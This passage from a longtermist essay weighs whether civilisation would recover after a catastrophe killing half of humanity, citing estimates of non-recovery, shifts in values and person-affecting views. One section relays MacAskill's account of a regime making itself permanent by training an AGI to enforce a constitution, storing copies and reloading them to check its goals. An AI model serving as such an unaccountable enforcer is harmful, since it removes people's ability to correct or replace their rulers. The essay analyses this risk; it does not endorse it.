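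Older records suggest that populations usually recover. *How long until recovery after collapse?* (Florian Jehn, 2024) describes an analysis of radiocarbon dates from sixteen earlier studies, which uses the number of dated remains as a rough measure of population over 30,000 years. Every region had declines, most of which lasted between 100 and 500 years, and the longest lasted about 2,000. Societies that had been through more declines recovered faster from the next one. Modern civilisation has been through almost none, so it may recover more slowly.

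### Whether anyone would be left

Civilisation could fail to recover because the survivors died out. Luisa Rodriguez (2020), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, examines three catastrophes of increasing severity. In the mildest, which resembles the reference case, half of humanity dies while buildings, roads and the climate remain intact. She doubts that civilisation would then collapse everywhere, because 4 billion survivors could probably keep food, water and power systems working somewhere. Others, including Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a manual for rebuilding civilisation, are more pessimistic and point out that modern industries depend on parts and materials from all over the world.

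If those systems failed everywhere, the remaining stocks of food and other goods would support billions of people for only several months to a year. Rodriguez expects violent competition to leave perhaps 10 to 100 million survivors, who could live on the remaining supplies for a year to a decade or more while they learned to farm, fish and hunt. Such a collapse would kill about 99% of humanity, far more than the half who die in the reference case used in the earlier sections.

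Even 10 million people would be far more than the minimum viable population, the smallest isolated group likely to persist for many generations. Rodriguez uses a range of 100 to 1,000. Baum and colleagues report estimates from 150 to 40,000, and note that bands of perhaps 70 people may have founded the first populations of the Americas and Polynesia. They add that a group just large enough to avoid inbreeding could still die out from disease, storms or internal conflict, so a few hundred people on a remote island might last for generations and then disappear.

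Rodriguez uses a toy calculation to show how hard extinction would be. Suppose 8 million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is 0.99^800, or about one in 3,000. With the same 99% chance per group, extinction is more likely if the survivors live in fewer, larger groups. The chance rises to 45% with 80 groups of 100,000 and 92% with eight groups of a million. But she finds it implausible that a group of 100,000 people would have a 99% chance of leaving no survivors.

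The calculation depends heavily on the groups' fates being independent, as Rodriguez acknowledges. A drought or a poisoned well would strike some groups and spare others, but an extreme change of climate or an engineered disease that spread between groups might strike them all. Having more groups protects humanity against local failures, but if there is a 1% chance of a cause that would kill every group, the chance of extinction is at least 1%, however many groups there are.

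Her harsher cases have 800 million and 800,000 survivors, with wrecked infrastructure and years of severe cooling. She considers extinction within a generation very unlikely with 800 million survivors and fairly unlikely with 800,000. The cooling after a nuclear war would probably be milder in the Southern Hemisphere, where farming might continue in places such as Australia and New Zealand. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, when at least 99.999% of humanity has died. If these judgements are roughly right, most of the q in the reference case comes from scenarios in which survivors live on but do not rebuild, or die out much later.

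### Farming and industry a second time

Survivors who lost everything would have to develop farming and then industry again. Farming is the less worrying step. People in several parts of the world took it up independently, all within a few thousand years of each other after the last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago. Rodriguez (2022), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, takes this as evidence that a stable, warm climate was the main thing missing before. With such a climate, she expects farming would return within years, since people would already know it was possible.

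Survivors would also start with modern seed varieties, which are much more productive than the wild grasses that the first farmers used. Seed vaults in many countries hold traditional varieties that do not need modern chemicals. Baum and colleagues note that untended crops and livestock could die out, which would make a late recovery harder, but that worn-out soils would improve with time, which would make it easier. They think there is a good chance that farming would never disappear, and only a small chance that it would disappear permanently.

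Climate is the main reason to doubt that civilisation would recover. Modern humans lived through earlier warm periods without farming, perhaps because those periods were less stable. Baum and colleagues use a sample of three warm periods to make a rough starting estimate that one in three is suitable for farming. Greenhouse gases could extend the present warm period by 30,000 to 500,000 years, which would give survivors more time, but in a hotter world than the first farmers knew. Rodriguez has become more pessimistic since she wrote her draft, mainly because extreme warming might make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

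The return of industry is harder to predict, because industrialisation began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. Some economic historians think that the Roman Empire or Song China came close to industrialising. Song China had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machinery by the early twelfth century. If growing markets were the main requirement, industrialisation was likely to happen sooner or later. It may instead have required cheap coal, expensive labour and a scientific culture in the same place at once. The single origin doesn't show which explanation is right, because Britain's methods spread too fast for any other society to industrialise independently.

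Baum and colleagues tentatively give about equal chances that industry, once lost, would or would not return. Their reasons are that Britain happened to meet many conditions when it industrialised, and that a society might have only a few thousand years in each warm period to meet them again. The second reason fits poorly with their own estimate of how long greenhouse gases could prolong the present warm period. A window of 30,000 years or more would allow many more attempts, if the climate stayed good enough for farming.

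In *How long until recovery after collapse?*, Jehn estimates that going from hunting and gathering to industry would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. He adds up typical durations for each stage, allowing about 2,000 years to reach established farming, 2,500 to reach a complex pre-industrial state, and 500 to industrialise. These durations come from societies that completed each stage under good conditions, so they are little help in estimating how often societies get stuck. Jehn thinks a return to pre-industrial levels is likely if the environment is not too badly damaged, and calls anything beyond that "quite uncertain".

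### What the survivors would inherit

A second industrial revolution would differ from the first because the survivors would live among the remains of our civilisation, including its libraries. Rodriguez counts about 2.6 million libraries in the world, some 700,000 of them in countries with neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear allies. About 80,000 are in countries that have very dry regions, where books can last for centuries, and that would probably stay out of a nuclear war. After the atomic bomb, James Conant, the president of Harvard, worried that knowledge could be lost and asked his chief librarian about burying microfilm copies of the most important works. The librarian drew up a plan for 500,000 volumes, but they dropped it, partly because libraries in university towns would probably survive anyway.

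Books cannot preserve every skill. For many centuries, builders could not make concrete as the Romans had, even though they could still examine the Pantheon. Small populations also lose skills because most pupils end up slightly worse than their teachers, and a small group rarely produces one who is better. But survivors would not need to recover everything at once. They would prevent a great many deaths with very simple tools if they knew that germs cause disease, that boiling makes water safe, and that sugar and salt in clean water can save people with severe diarrhoea.

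Machines would help even when nobody could run them. Rodriguez gives the example of the precision screw, which took toolmakers two or three hundred years to perfect. Anyone who found one could use it to make more. Scrap metal in ruined cities would replace much of the high-grade ore that earlier generations already mined. During the Bosnian war, civilians built floating generators from car parts.

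Fuel is the most serious material worry. Miners have already taken most of the coal that was easiest to reach. Rodriguez replies that one surface mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850. Large accessible deposits therefore remain, but the mine relies on enormous modern machines that survivors might not be able to run. Charcoal from managed forests could replace some of the coal, and Baum and colleagues see promise in water power, although they still expect successive civilisations to be smaller because the fossil fuels will have gone. MacAskill's chapter, as A Happier World reports it, gives the difficulty of recovering without easy coal as an extra reason to stop burning it. If the easy coal runs out, 80 million survivors would find it very hard to industrialise, and repeated collapses would leave even fewer resources.

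Rodriguez turns these considerations into a forecast. She starts with 10,000 years as her best guess for how long industrialisation takes after farming begins, or 90,000 if Britain was very lucky. She then estimates how much each inheritance would speed recovery up or slow it down:

| What changes | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Leftover goods, less depleted resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Books and surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
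| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplied together, these factors make recovery roughly 3 to 90 times as fast. It would then take 100 to 3,700 years on the best guess, or 1,000 to 33,000 on the pessimistic one. Most of the speed-up comes from the institutions. Without that row, recovery could be anywhere from about half as fast to nine times as fast. Rodriguez is least sure of this row and calls her view on it very speculative. A catastrophe that destroyed courts, universities and the habit of testing ideas by experiment would remove much of the reason for optimism about timing, even if every library survived.

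### A second disaster before recovery

Slow recovery is not the same as no recovery. A civilisation that took 33,000 years to rebuild would still have almost all of a billion-year future ahead of it. The greater danger is that something else would kill the survivors first. Rodriguez's percentages fit a race between recovery and extinction, each with a constant chance per year. If recovery would take R years on average and extinction would come after E years on average, then:

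**Chance that extinction comes first = R / (R + E)**

For E, Rodriguez uses estimates of natural extinction risk based on how long our ancestors survived. The genus *Homo* has lasted so long that the yearly risk is probably below one in 870,000, from which she gets a 97% to 99.99% chance of recovery. Our own species has a shorter record, which shows only that the risk is below about one in 14,000 a year. With that upper limit and the pessimistic recovery times, the chance of recovery falls to between 32% and 93%. The 32% is an extreme case because it assumes both very slow recovery and a natural extinction risk far above its likely level.

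But natural hazards may be the smaller part of the danger. Beckstead calls a long pause in progress a "risky stall" and notes that people can go on using and spreading weapons they can no longer improve. The survivors of a war might still have nuclear warheads or dangerous pathogens. Small populations are also easier to destroy, since an epidemic that could never kill 8 billion people might kill 80,000.

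By the formula, if recovery takes 100 years and extinction has a one-in-10,000 chance each year until then, the chance that extinction comes first is 1%, the q of the reference case. If recovery takes 1,000 years under the same hazard, q rises to 9%. Even the annual natural risk of one in 870,000 would give a q of about one in 8,700 over a century's recovery, more than a thousand times the break-even value. A natural risk a hundred times lower would still leave q about ten times above break-even. This longer exposure to extinction is also what makes a delay risky, so the four-part sum should count it only once, under q.

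Survivors might farm for millions of years without ever industrialising. The formula leaves this out because it treats recovery as certain if they live long enough. Rodriguez doubts that they would all choose to reject technology, because every group would have to agree and keep agreeing, despite the obvious advantages of breaking the agreement. A reader commented on her post that birth rates may not rise again after a collapse. If they stayed below replacement level, the population would shrink even with plenty of food. High birth rates in past farming societies are some evidence against this, but those societies had no modern contraception and no memory of small families.

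### Published estimates of q

Few works estimate q, and their estimates do not all measure the same thing. The table orders them by how bad a situation each assumes at the start. The figures for the 2020 Rodriguez cases cover only the chance of extinction within a generation.

| Work | What has already happened | Chance of no recovery | Kind of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell | Mass death: hundreds of millions | Well under one half | Informal guess |
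| Rodriguez | Mass death: 50%, then collapse | Extinction "exceedingly unlikely" | Stocks of goods, toy calculation, interviews |
| Rodriguez | Mass death: 90%, with severe cooling | Extinction "very unlikely" | As above, plus climate studies |
| A Happier World | Mass death: 99% | Recovery likely, no figure | Summary of MacAskill's argument |
| Rodriguez | Mass death: 99.99%, with cooling | Extinction "fairly unlikely" | Rough calculation |
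| Baum and colleagues | Loss of industry, farming present | About one half | Hand-drawn sketch of their judgement |
| Rodriguez | Loss of industry and farming | 0.01% to 3%, or up to 68% with the higher natural risk | Guessed recovery times, natural extinction rates |
| Jehn | Return to hunting and gathering | "Quite uncertain", no figure | Durations of past development |

To estimate q for the reference case, the numbers for lost industry have to be multiplied by the chance that killing half of humanity would destroy industry everywhere. With Baum and colleagues' even odds, a 2% chance of worldwide industrial collapse gives a q of 1%. With the 3% at the top of Rodriguez's main range, a q of 1% requires a one-in-three chance of collapse. Her lowest figure, 0.01%, and a 1% chance of collapse give a q of one in a million, which is still ten times the break-even value. The reference figure of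 1% is therefore reasonable, but so are figures several times higher and a hundred times lower.

Some well-known estimates combine the chance of a catastrophe with the chance that humanity never regains its potential afterwards. Ord's *The precipice*, for example, puts the existential risk from nuclear war over the next century at about one in 1,000. This would imply a q of at most about 1% if a war as deadly as the reference catastrophe had a 10% chance of happening in that century, or at most about 5% if the chance were 2%.

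Work on emergency food has a similar complication. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* models civilisation collapsing and not recovering after agriculture fails, with some inputs taken from a survey of risk researchers. An earlier model, *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes*, began with non-recovery alone and then added other routes to long-term harm, such as totalitarian rule and worse values in advanced AI. An overall loss that includes those routes would be too high as an estimate of q, because part of it belongs under s.

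The broad agreement that recovery is likely is weaker evidence than the number of works suggests. *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, an interview by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that very few people have studied recovery seriously. These researchers also draw on each other. Dartnell supervised Rodriguez's research and MacAskill advised her, while Baum and colleagues and Jehn also refer to Dartnell's manual. Rodriguez warns that parts of her 2022 post are probably substantially wrong, and says she published it partly because other researchers were already building on it.

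Haydn Belfield wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse* and also advised Rodriguez. He thinks unrecoverable collapse is unlikely but can't be ruled out, and that the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate a world that did recover.

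## Whether a rebuilt civilisation would have worse prospects

Belfield asks which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world. This is largely a question about the residual loss, s, which is the share of the future's value still missing once civilisation has regained its former technology. An s of only one in ten million would mean losing as much value as the reference catastrophe's century of delay.

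By Bostrom's conversion between risk and delay, a fall of five percentage points in the chance of a good long-term outcome is as bad as about 50 million years of delay, or half a million reference setbacks. If a good outcome had been almost certain before the fall, s would be about 5%. If the chance fell from 50% to 45%, s would be 10%. The equivalent delay would then double to about 100 million years, because delaying a future loses less expected value when that future is less likely to be good.

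Unlike q, s can be negative, since a rebuilt civilisation might have better prospects than the one it replaced. It can also exceed 100%, if the rebuilt civilisation's future would be worse than no future at all. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, an essay that measures catastrophes in "units of extinction", allows for losses above one unit. It also criticises how little of the work on life after a catastrophe covers anything beyond the probability of recovery.

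### Values and political institutions

In *Odds of recovering values after collapse*, Aldred (2022) treats the recovery of technology as nearly certain and asks readers about values instead. They are asked to imagine 100 worlds like ours in which 90% of people die and technology later recovers in full, and to estimate in how many humanity would end up with worse, similar or better values. Good values include democracy and equality, and totalitarianism is the standard example of bad ones. Values count as "similar" if the difference fades in the long run. One commenter guessed that values would be better in 55 worlds and worse in 45.

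Beckstead's GiveWell post gives the main reason to expect worse prospects. Democracy, religious tolerance, the abolition of slavery and women's equality advanced mostly in the last few centuries, and he suspects that scholars agree even less about their causes than about the causes of industrialisation. A society can reinforce intolerance as steadily as openness, and in a globalised world one culture could spread everywhere. In *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill adds that we should expect a rerun of history to produce a less democratic world than ours. He also expects survivors to be less cooperative, less trusting and less open to new moral ideas.

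The argument from a rerun of history works only if our values are better than average. Commenting on Aldred's question, one person thought they probably were, because the Qing, Ottoman, Soviet or Nazi empires might have become dominant instead. Another replied that a different dominant power might have created a more equal economy sooner. OscarD (2026), in *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, notes that people in every age, probably including the Romans, have congratulated themselves on their moral progress. He still finds the case for real progress strong, and expects values to regress only partly, because survivors would remember, for example, that slavery is wrong.

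OscarD is more doubtful that a catastrophe would destroy democracies in particular. After a nuclear war followed by years of cold and darkness, the places that fared best would probably include Australia, New Zealand and southern South America, which are unusually democratic. The survivors who mattered most for the long term would be those who industrialised first, and he cites evidence that inclusive political institutions help economies grow. He also had the AI model Claude compile and score 74 past civilisations, and found about four independent origins of democracy: ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois and Tlaxcala in Mexico. He calls this weak evidence. *Democratic Resilience*, a literature review, offers some support, reporting that societies with wider political participation tended to recover better from disasters such as large volcanic eruptions.

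These arguments show that democracy would probably return somewhere, but not that it would prevail. Even OscarD agrees that a civilisation after collapse would, in expectation, be less democratic than today's. His scenario leaves fewer than a billion people alive and Aldred's leaves about 800 million, whereas the reference catastrophe leaves 4 billion, many of them with working courts, schools and parliaments. Values would worsen less in the reference case, so s is probably closer to zero there than in either of their scenarios.

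### How a temporary regime could become permanent

Two centuries of bad government would destroy almost none of the value of a billion-year future if good government then returned. David Denkenberger, commenting on OscarD's post, described two ways good government might not return. A weakened world could be more vulnerable to a global totalitarian regime that never ends. Or people could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as humans at most tasks, while their values were temporarily worse, and those values could then become fixed in the AGI.

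*Persistent Path-Dependence* (MacAskill, 2025) explains how a regime could make itself last. A dominant state could write a constitution, train an AGI to enforce it, and give that AGI control over military and police robots. It could store copies of the AGI in many places so that no single attack would destroy it. Whenever the AGI changed as it learned, the state could reload the original copy to check that the newer one still had the same goals. Dictators have always died, and their successors have had different ideas. A ruler could avoid this by copying his own mind or choosing the preferences of the next generation, if either became possible.

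The regime need not be secure at first. MacAskill and Guive Assadi, his co-author on a later paper, imagine a dictator who can initially hold power for only ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and reaches AGI within those twenty. Beckstead also worried that an authoritarian government could establish itself during a long stall in progress and gain permanent control when technology advanced again.

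A dictator could establish permanent tyranny without a catastrophe, so the residual loss includes only the increase in its probability. Suppose that probability is 10% on the present course and 12% after recovery, and that tyranny would destroy nearly all value. The chance of avoiding tyranny then falls from 90% to 88%, so s is about 2% (2/90).

### War and the prospects for compromise

In *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013), Brian Tomasik judges futures by how well people with different values cooperate, especially when they build AGI. States that fear each other would race to build whatever worked, while cooperating states could move slowly and take many people's values into account. Tomasik suggests that the race might make the future 10% worse in expectation, or even 1,000% worse, a range too wide to rely on.

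His evidence comes from nuclear weapons. The Second World War led to the Manhattan Project, which needed more than 130,000 workers, and the Cold War spread nuclear weapons to more countries. Conflicts with neighbours led India, Pakistan and Israel to start nuclear programmes. War brings public money, a willingness to take risks, and lasting hostility that makes agreement difficult. Each of these would make an AGI project more dangerous.

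This record is good evidence that conflict speeds up dangerous technology. Tomasik argues more briefly for the earlier step, that catastrophes cause conflict. Colin Rust's comments under the GiveWell post support that step a little by pointing out that the First World War arguably caused or worsened both the 1918 influenza and the Second World War. Beckstead adds that the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of researchers in a secret biological weapons programme even when the great powers were not directly at war, and a more violent world with better technology could do much worse.

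Tomasik calls a severe catastrophe a "roll of the dice" on how society develops, and thinks the future has more room to get worse than to get better. He also warns against relying on OscarD's hope that prosperity will select for freedom. He argues that military competition forces societies to improve their technology but nothing comparable forces them to become democratic, and cites China as a technologically advanced country without democracy.

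Not all of Tomasik's conclusions about value carry over to the total view, because he writes partly for negative utilitarians, who want to minimise suffering and give happiness no weight. They may fear that settling space could spread suffering, so they can regard even extinction as an improvement. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a rebuilt world and still disagree about the sign of s. In a note added in 2015, Tomasik withdrew his support for reducing existential risks other than AI, because some of them, such as engineered diseases, seemed too likely to kill everyone rather than just cause disorder. The note does not change his argument about war.

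### Reasons prospects might improve

Survivors might take the next danger more seriously. Beckstead doubts that they would apply the lesson to other kinds of hazard, because people often cite the 1918 influenza when they argue for protection against pandemics but hardly ever when they discuss nuclear weapons. Soeren Mindermann objected in the comments that the influenza was not a failure of global coordination, whereas many other great risks depend on coordination. Survivors might therefore learn a more general lesson from a catastrophe that countries could have prevented by cooperating. Beckstead replied that coordination failures had contributed to many terrible wars, which had done little to help countries cooperate on climate change.

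The founding of the United Nations after the Second World War supports Mindermann's view. Tomasik mentions it, along with a 1954 experiment in which two hostile groups of campers came together when they had to solve a shared problem, but he thinks violence usually leads to more violence. MacAskill finds that the world is not much better prepared for a pandemic than it was before COVID-19, and that confidence in vaccines appears to be lower. COVID-19 killed a tiny fraction of the number who die in the reference case, so it is weak evidence of how people would respond to losing half of humanity.

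A better argument that prospects would improve is that humanity could gain time. If a catastrophe set back industry more than science and morals, humanity would be more mature when it next reached dangerous technologies. Beckstead replied that people can do little to prepare for such technologies decades in advance, because they don't yet know what work will be needed. He thought the character of the people and institutions in charge matters more, and that a catastrophe would endanger it. Mindermann pointed out that time could improve their character too. A few more centuries of social progress like the last few might leave much better institutions, and someone who expects ours to be unready for AI could see a catastrophe as the only way to get those centuries.

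Beckstead accepted that institutions might improve with more time, but saw no reason to think a catastrophe would slow technology more than social progress, since it would threaten the causes of both. He also expected civilisation to be reasonably well prepared on its present course, so he thought a major disruption could raise the danger by more than it could lower it. This last inference depends heavily on how high the risk already is. If the present course has a 10% risk of disaster, the risk can rise by 90 percentage points but fall by only 10. Someone who puts the risk at 90% could accept the rest of Beckstead's argument and still reach the opposite conclusion about s, because the risk could then fall by much more than it could rise.

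A rebuilt civilisation might also avoid some faults of this one, such as environmental damage, inequality and its treatment of animals. Beckstead thinks modern progress is clearly good on balance, and that people could correct its faults with far less harm than a catastrophe would cause. The existence of less harmful remedies is a conclusive reason not to welcome a catastrophe, but it is no evidence that s is positive, because people may never use them. Tomasik suggests that survivors with less oil and mineral wealth might govern themselves better. Some political scientists think such wealth encourages authoritarian rule, but other studies dispute this, and some find that resources help.

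### A second attempt at advanced AI

All these mechanisms meet in the question of how well a rebuilt civilisation would handle AI. Suppose that the main threat to the long-term future is an AI whose goals conflict with human ones. Let r be the chance that it ruins the future on the present course, and r′ the chance that it does so after recovery. If AI is the only thing that differs, then:

**s = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)**

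If r is 20%, s is about 6% if a second attempt would raise r to 25%, and about −6% if it would lower r to 15%. A fall in r of only 0.8 percentage points would cancel the reference catastrophe's 1% chance of no recovery.

*Longtermist Consequences of a New Dark Age?*, a short forum post, considers whether a collapse of civilisation this decade, caused by engineered diseases, would avert a disaster from AI or only postpone it by a century or so. Postponement alone leaves r′ equal to r. The odds change only if the delay affects who builds AI, what they know or how much they hurry.

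Beckstead expected a rebuilt civilisation to do worse than ours. He compared capable scientists in open societies with less thoughtful ones working for an authoritarian regime in a violent world. This compares the best version of the present with a poor version of the future. The gap is smaller if companies and governments are already racing, and it could reverse if the survivors were less divided than we are.

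The knowledge and equipment that survivors inherit would also have opposing effects. Research papers and salvaged computers could bring back the ability to build AI before anyone had rebuilt the institutions to supervise it, but AI safety research would survive in the same libraries. OscarD suggests adding moral literature to the collections most likely to last, which would be a cheap way to lower s, even for someone unsure whether s is positive or negative.

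The cause of the catastrophe matters too. In OscarD's scenario, a country falling behind in the race to superintelligence panics and starts a war that becomes nuclear. A world where that happens was already handling AI badly, so r was high and a second attempt would have more room for improvement. The survivors might also remember what had started the war. A natural pandemic would not be evidence about r. On the other hand, Tomasik's evidence suggests that a war would leave hostility behind, while a pandemic might not. None of these writers estimates r′, and the considerations are too evenly matched to support a confident guess.

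### Futures between the extremes

The formula for a second attempt treats the future as either saved or ruined. So does Bostrom's rule of thumb for improving the long term, which he calls Maxipok: maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, argue against it. The rule would be sound if nearly all possible futures were either almost worthless or close to some very high value, an assumption they call Dichotomy. They split any change in the future's expected value into two terms:

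**Change = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)**

P is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K is the average value of the future if humanity avoids one. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean without and with the event in question. Suppose our civilisation has an 80% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe (P₀), a recovered one has a 76% chance (P₁), and K₁ is 10% lower than K₀. Then s, the share of expected value lost, is 14.5%. The higher risk accounts for 5 percentage points of this, so an estimate based only on existential risk would miss the other 9.5 points, which come from the lower value of successful futures.

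The two terms can also conflict. In an example from the paper, forming a strong world government would remove a 1% risk of extinction by bioterrorism, but would make civilisation permanently 5% less valuable because it would be more authoritarian and less diverse. Following maxipok would mean forming the government, even though this would lose about five times as much expected value as it saved. Survivors of a world war might well choose such a government, in which case they would be safer than we are, and s would still be positive.

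There are some serious arguments for dichotomy. Bostrom suggested that any sufficiently good civilisation would gradually approach the best course. If so, a rebuilt civilisation could start with worse values and still reach the same outcome. MacAskill and Assadi reply that a ruler might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid the arguments that could change his mind. Very rich people might spend nearly all their wealth on moral causes after satisfying their own wants, but those causes could be mistaken, such as filling the galaxy with temples.

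Another defence is that value has a ceiling, and that most surviving civilisations would come near it. Many people would consider a happy, free and peaceful society of a hundred billion people about as good as a future needs to be. But the badness of suffering seems to have no such limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims looks about ten times as bad. Futures with great suffering could therefore still differ enormously in value, and a catastrophe that made them more likely would cause a large loss.

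The defence of Dichotomy that MacAskill and Assadi find hardest to dismiss is that the best use of resources might be more than a thousand times as good as nearly every other likely use, so almost every future that missed it would be close to worthless by comparison. They are agnostic about this, but argue that even if it is true, different groups might divide space between them, and only some would use their share well. If a catastrophe cut the share of space held by the groups that use it well from 70% to 60%, the future would lose a seventh of its value without extinction or drastic collapse. Uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy, since someone who gives weight both to futures being sharply divided in value and to their being evenly spread should, on the whole, expect some in between.

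This case against Dichotomy is persuasive, but it doesn't show that s is large. Even if Dichotomy were true, s need not be zero, because a catastrophe could still change the odds of getting a good future rather than a worthless one. If futures lie on a continuum of value, a civilisation can rebuild every factory and laboratory, avoid every later disaster, and still have lost a large share of its future's value. If that share were as high as a half, the original event would count as an existential catastrophe under Greaves's expected-value definition.

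The comparison with extinction also changes if another civilisation would replace ours. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived, and he sees about a 50% chance that aliens would otherwise settle this part of space. If these civilisations would be as good as ours, human extinction would destroy only about a quarter of the value it would without replacements. An s of 5% would then be a fifth as bad as extinction instead of a twentieth. Tomasik puts the chance of a replacement species settling space at only about 10%, which would change the comparison much less.

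### Whether anyone can know the sign

Beckstead and MacAskill expect a rebuilt civilisation to have worse prospects. OscarD expects similar values but thinks others have been too confident, and the commenter on Aldred's question leaned slightly towards better ones. These are all careful guesses. The evidence for a positive s seems slightly stronger to the extent that a catastrophe leads to war, because there is a historical record of how war affects weapons programmes. The argument from extra time depends on social progress continuing through the rebuilding, which nobody has observed after a disaster on this scale.

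Even a reliable answer to Aldred's question would not determine the sign of s, because the question covers only how often values would be better or worse, not by how much. Suppose 55 of the 100 worlds recover with a future that is 5% more valuable, and the other 45 with one that is 10% less valuable. Expected value then falls by 1.75%, even though most of the worlds improve.

Arguments that seem balanced are not enough reason to treat s as zero, because a single new argument could change its expected value substantially. Someone who thinks a gain of 20% and a loss of 20% equally likely has an expected s of zero. If one new argument moves her to 52.5% for the loss, her expected s becomes 1%, as much as the whole chance of no recovery. Evidence that s was zero would make her estimate more stable, but it would have to show that civilisations end up with the same prospects whatever their history,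 or that every difference fades in time. MacAskill's account of how AI could make institutions permanent is a reason to doubt that differences would fade, and the arguments for convergence are weak.

Others may be unable to give a single probability. If they can say only that s lies between −5% and 10%, the reference catastrophe's effect on the future, including its 1% chance of no recovery, ranges from a gain of about 4% to a loss of about 11%. The effect is a gain if s is below about −1%. Tomasik argued that nobody should support catastrophes even if they did turn out to improve the long-term future. He reasoned that so many people care deeply about preventing them that anyone who wants a better future should look for ways of improving it that others can accept.

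## What the same catastrophe costs on person-affecting views

Someone who counts only the people now alive can ignore most of the uncertainty about the residual loss, s, because nearly everyone a worse future would affect has not been born yet. The loss from the reference catastrophe is then the 160 billion years of life lost by the dead, plus whatever the survivors suffer, compared with 320 billion years lost in extinction. Governments do much the same when they value a safety measure by the lives it would save.

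At today's population, Parfit's 99% war would destroy about 317 billion years of life, within 1% of the loss from extinction. The difference between peace and the war is then 99 times as great as the difference between the war and extinction, whereas Parfit thought the second difference was greater.

The survivors' suffering can bring the reference catastrophe closer to extinction in badness. If hunger, grief and disorder made their remaining 40 years half as good, they would lose the equivalent of another 80 billion years of life, and the catastrophe would be three-quarters as bad as extinction. If those years were not worth living, the catastrophe would be at least as bad as a painless extinction.

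The 1% chance of no recovery adds very little to the expected loss. If a permanent collapse took ten further years of life from every survivor, that chance would add 0.4 billion years, or 0.25% of the loss from the deaths.

### Why the delay harms nobody born later

Bostrom's point that a catastrophe changes who is born also applies to the delay it causes. After a 100-year setback, a girl born sixty years after the catastrophe grows up with the technology of forty years before it, but without the catastrophe she would never have been born. This is the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous.

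The blog post *Person-affecting views may be dominated* (2019) cites the philosopher Michael Plant, who concludes that altruists should focus on short-run effects on long-lived creatures that already exist, which include humans and dogs but not chickens or ants.

The 10²³ lives that a century's delay could prevent therefore do not count on these views, and neither do the children and grandchildren the dead would have had.

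Parfit's examples make this conclusion hard to accept. In one, discussed in Beckstead's doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), there is money for only one of two medical programmes. The first would test pregnant women and treat a condition that would otherwise disable the child. The second would test women who plan to conceive, and would tell those with a different, temporary condition to wait two months. Either programme would result in 1,000 fewer disabled children. The first helps children who will exist anyway, while the second leads to the conception of different children. On a strict person-affecting view, only the first benefits any child, yet to Beckstead the two seem equally good.

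Anyone who agrees with him about the programmes also has a reason to care about the century of rebuilding. Its lower living standards would matter regardless of who had to live with them, just as the disabilities do.

### Which later people count

Beckstead sorts person-affecting views by whom they treat as "extra", meaning people whose interests count for less or not at all. Presentists treat everyone who doesn't exist now as extra, while necessitarians treat only people whose existence depends on our choice as extra. Comparativists treat people as extra if they exist in only one of the two outcomes being compared, which amounts to necessitarianism when there are only two options.

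Actualists ignore the welfare of people who will never actually exist, so their judgement of a catastrophe depends on whether it happens. If it does, the people born during the rebuilding are actual, and their welfare counts in the catastrophe's favour as long as their lives are worth living. The people it prevented don't count, so after enough generations the catastrophe is an improvement on this view. If it never happens, the same reasoning makes it a disaster that humanity was right to avoid.

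On asymmetric views, there is a reason not to create people whose lives would not be worth living, but no matching reason to create people who would be happy. *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) separates two questions that these views leave open. The first is what to do when different people would exist in each outcome and one group would be better off. On a narrow view, nobody in the worse-off group has a complaint, provided their lives are good. On a wide view, we should still generally choose the better lives, as in the case of the medical programmes. The second question is whether the good lives of extra people can justify making people who would exist anyway worse off, which soft views allow and hard views rule out.

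An example shows how much these differences matter. Suppose the population stays at 4 billion for the century after the reference catastrophe. Of the 400 billion years of life in that century, the survivors live 160 billion and people born later live 240 billion. Without the catastrophe, people born later would have lived 480 billion. Suppose also that their lives would have been as good as lives are now without the catastrophe, but are on average three-quarters as good during the rebuilding. Finally, suppose the share of years in lives not worth living rises from 1% to 5%, and that such a year is as bad as an ordinary year is good. The table leaves out the survivors' own losses and everything after the century.

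| View | What counts | Loss, in billions of ordinary years |
|---|---|---|
| Present people only | Nothing | 0 |
| People who exist regardless | Children already conceived | Close to 0 |
| Strict asymmetric, narrow | The increase in misery | 7 |
| Wide | Worse lives for as many people as exist either way | 60 |
| Half weight for extra people | Worse lives and missing lives, halved | 150 |
| Total view | Worse lives and missing lives | 300 |

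The loss on the strict asymmetric view could easily be negative. The catastrophe halves the population, so it reduces total misery unless the share of bad lives at least doubles. If that share rose only from 1% to 1.5%, the rebuilding century would count as a gain.

The loss on the wide view depends on how good later lives would have been without the catastrophe. If they would have been twice as good as lives are now, the loss rises from 60 billion to 300 billion years, nearly twice the loss from the deaths.

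### How people rank Parfit's three outcomes

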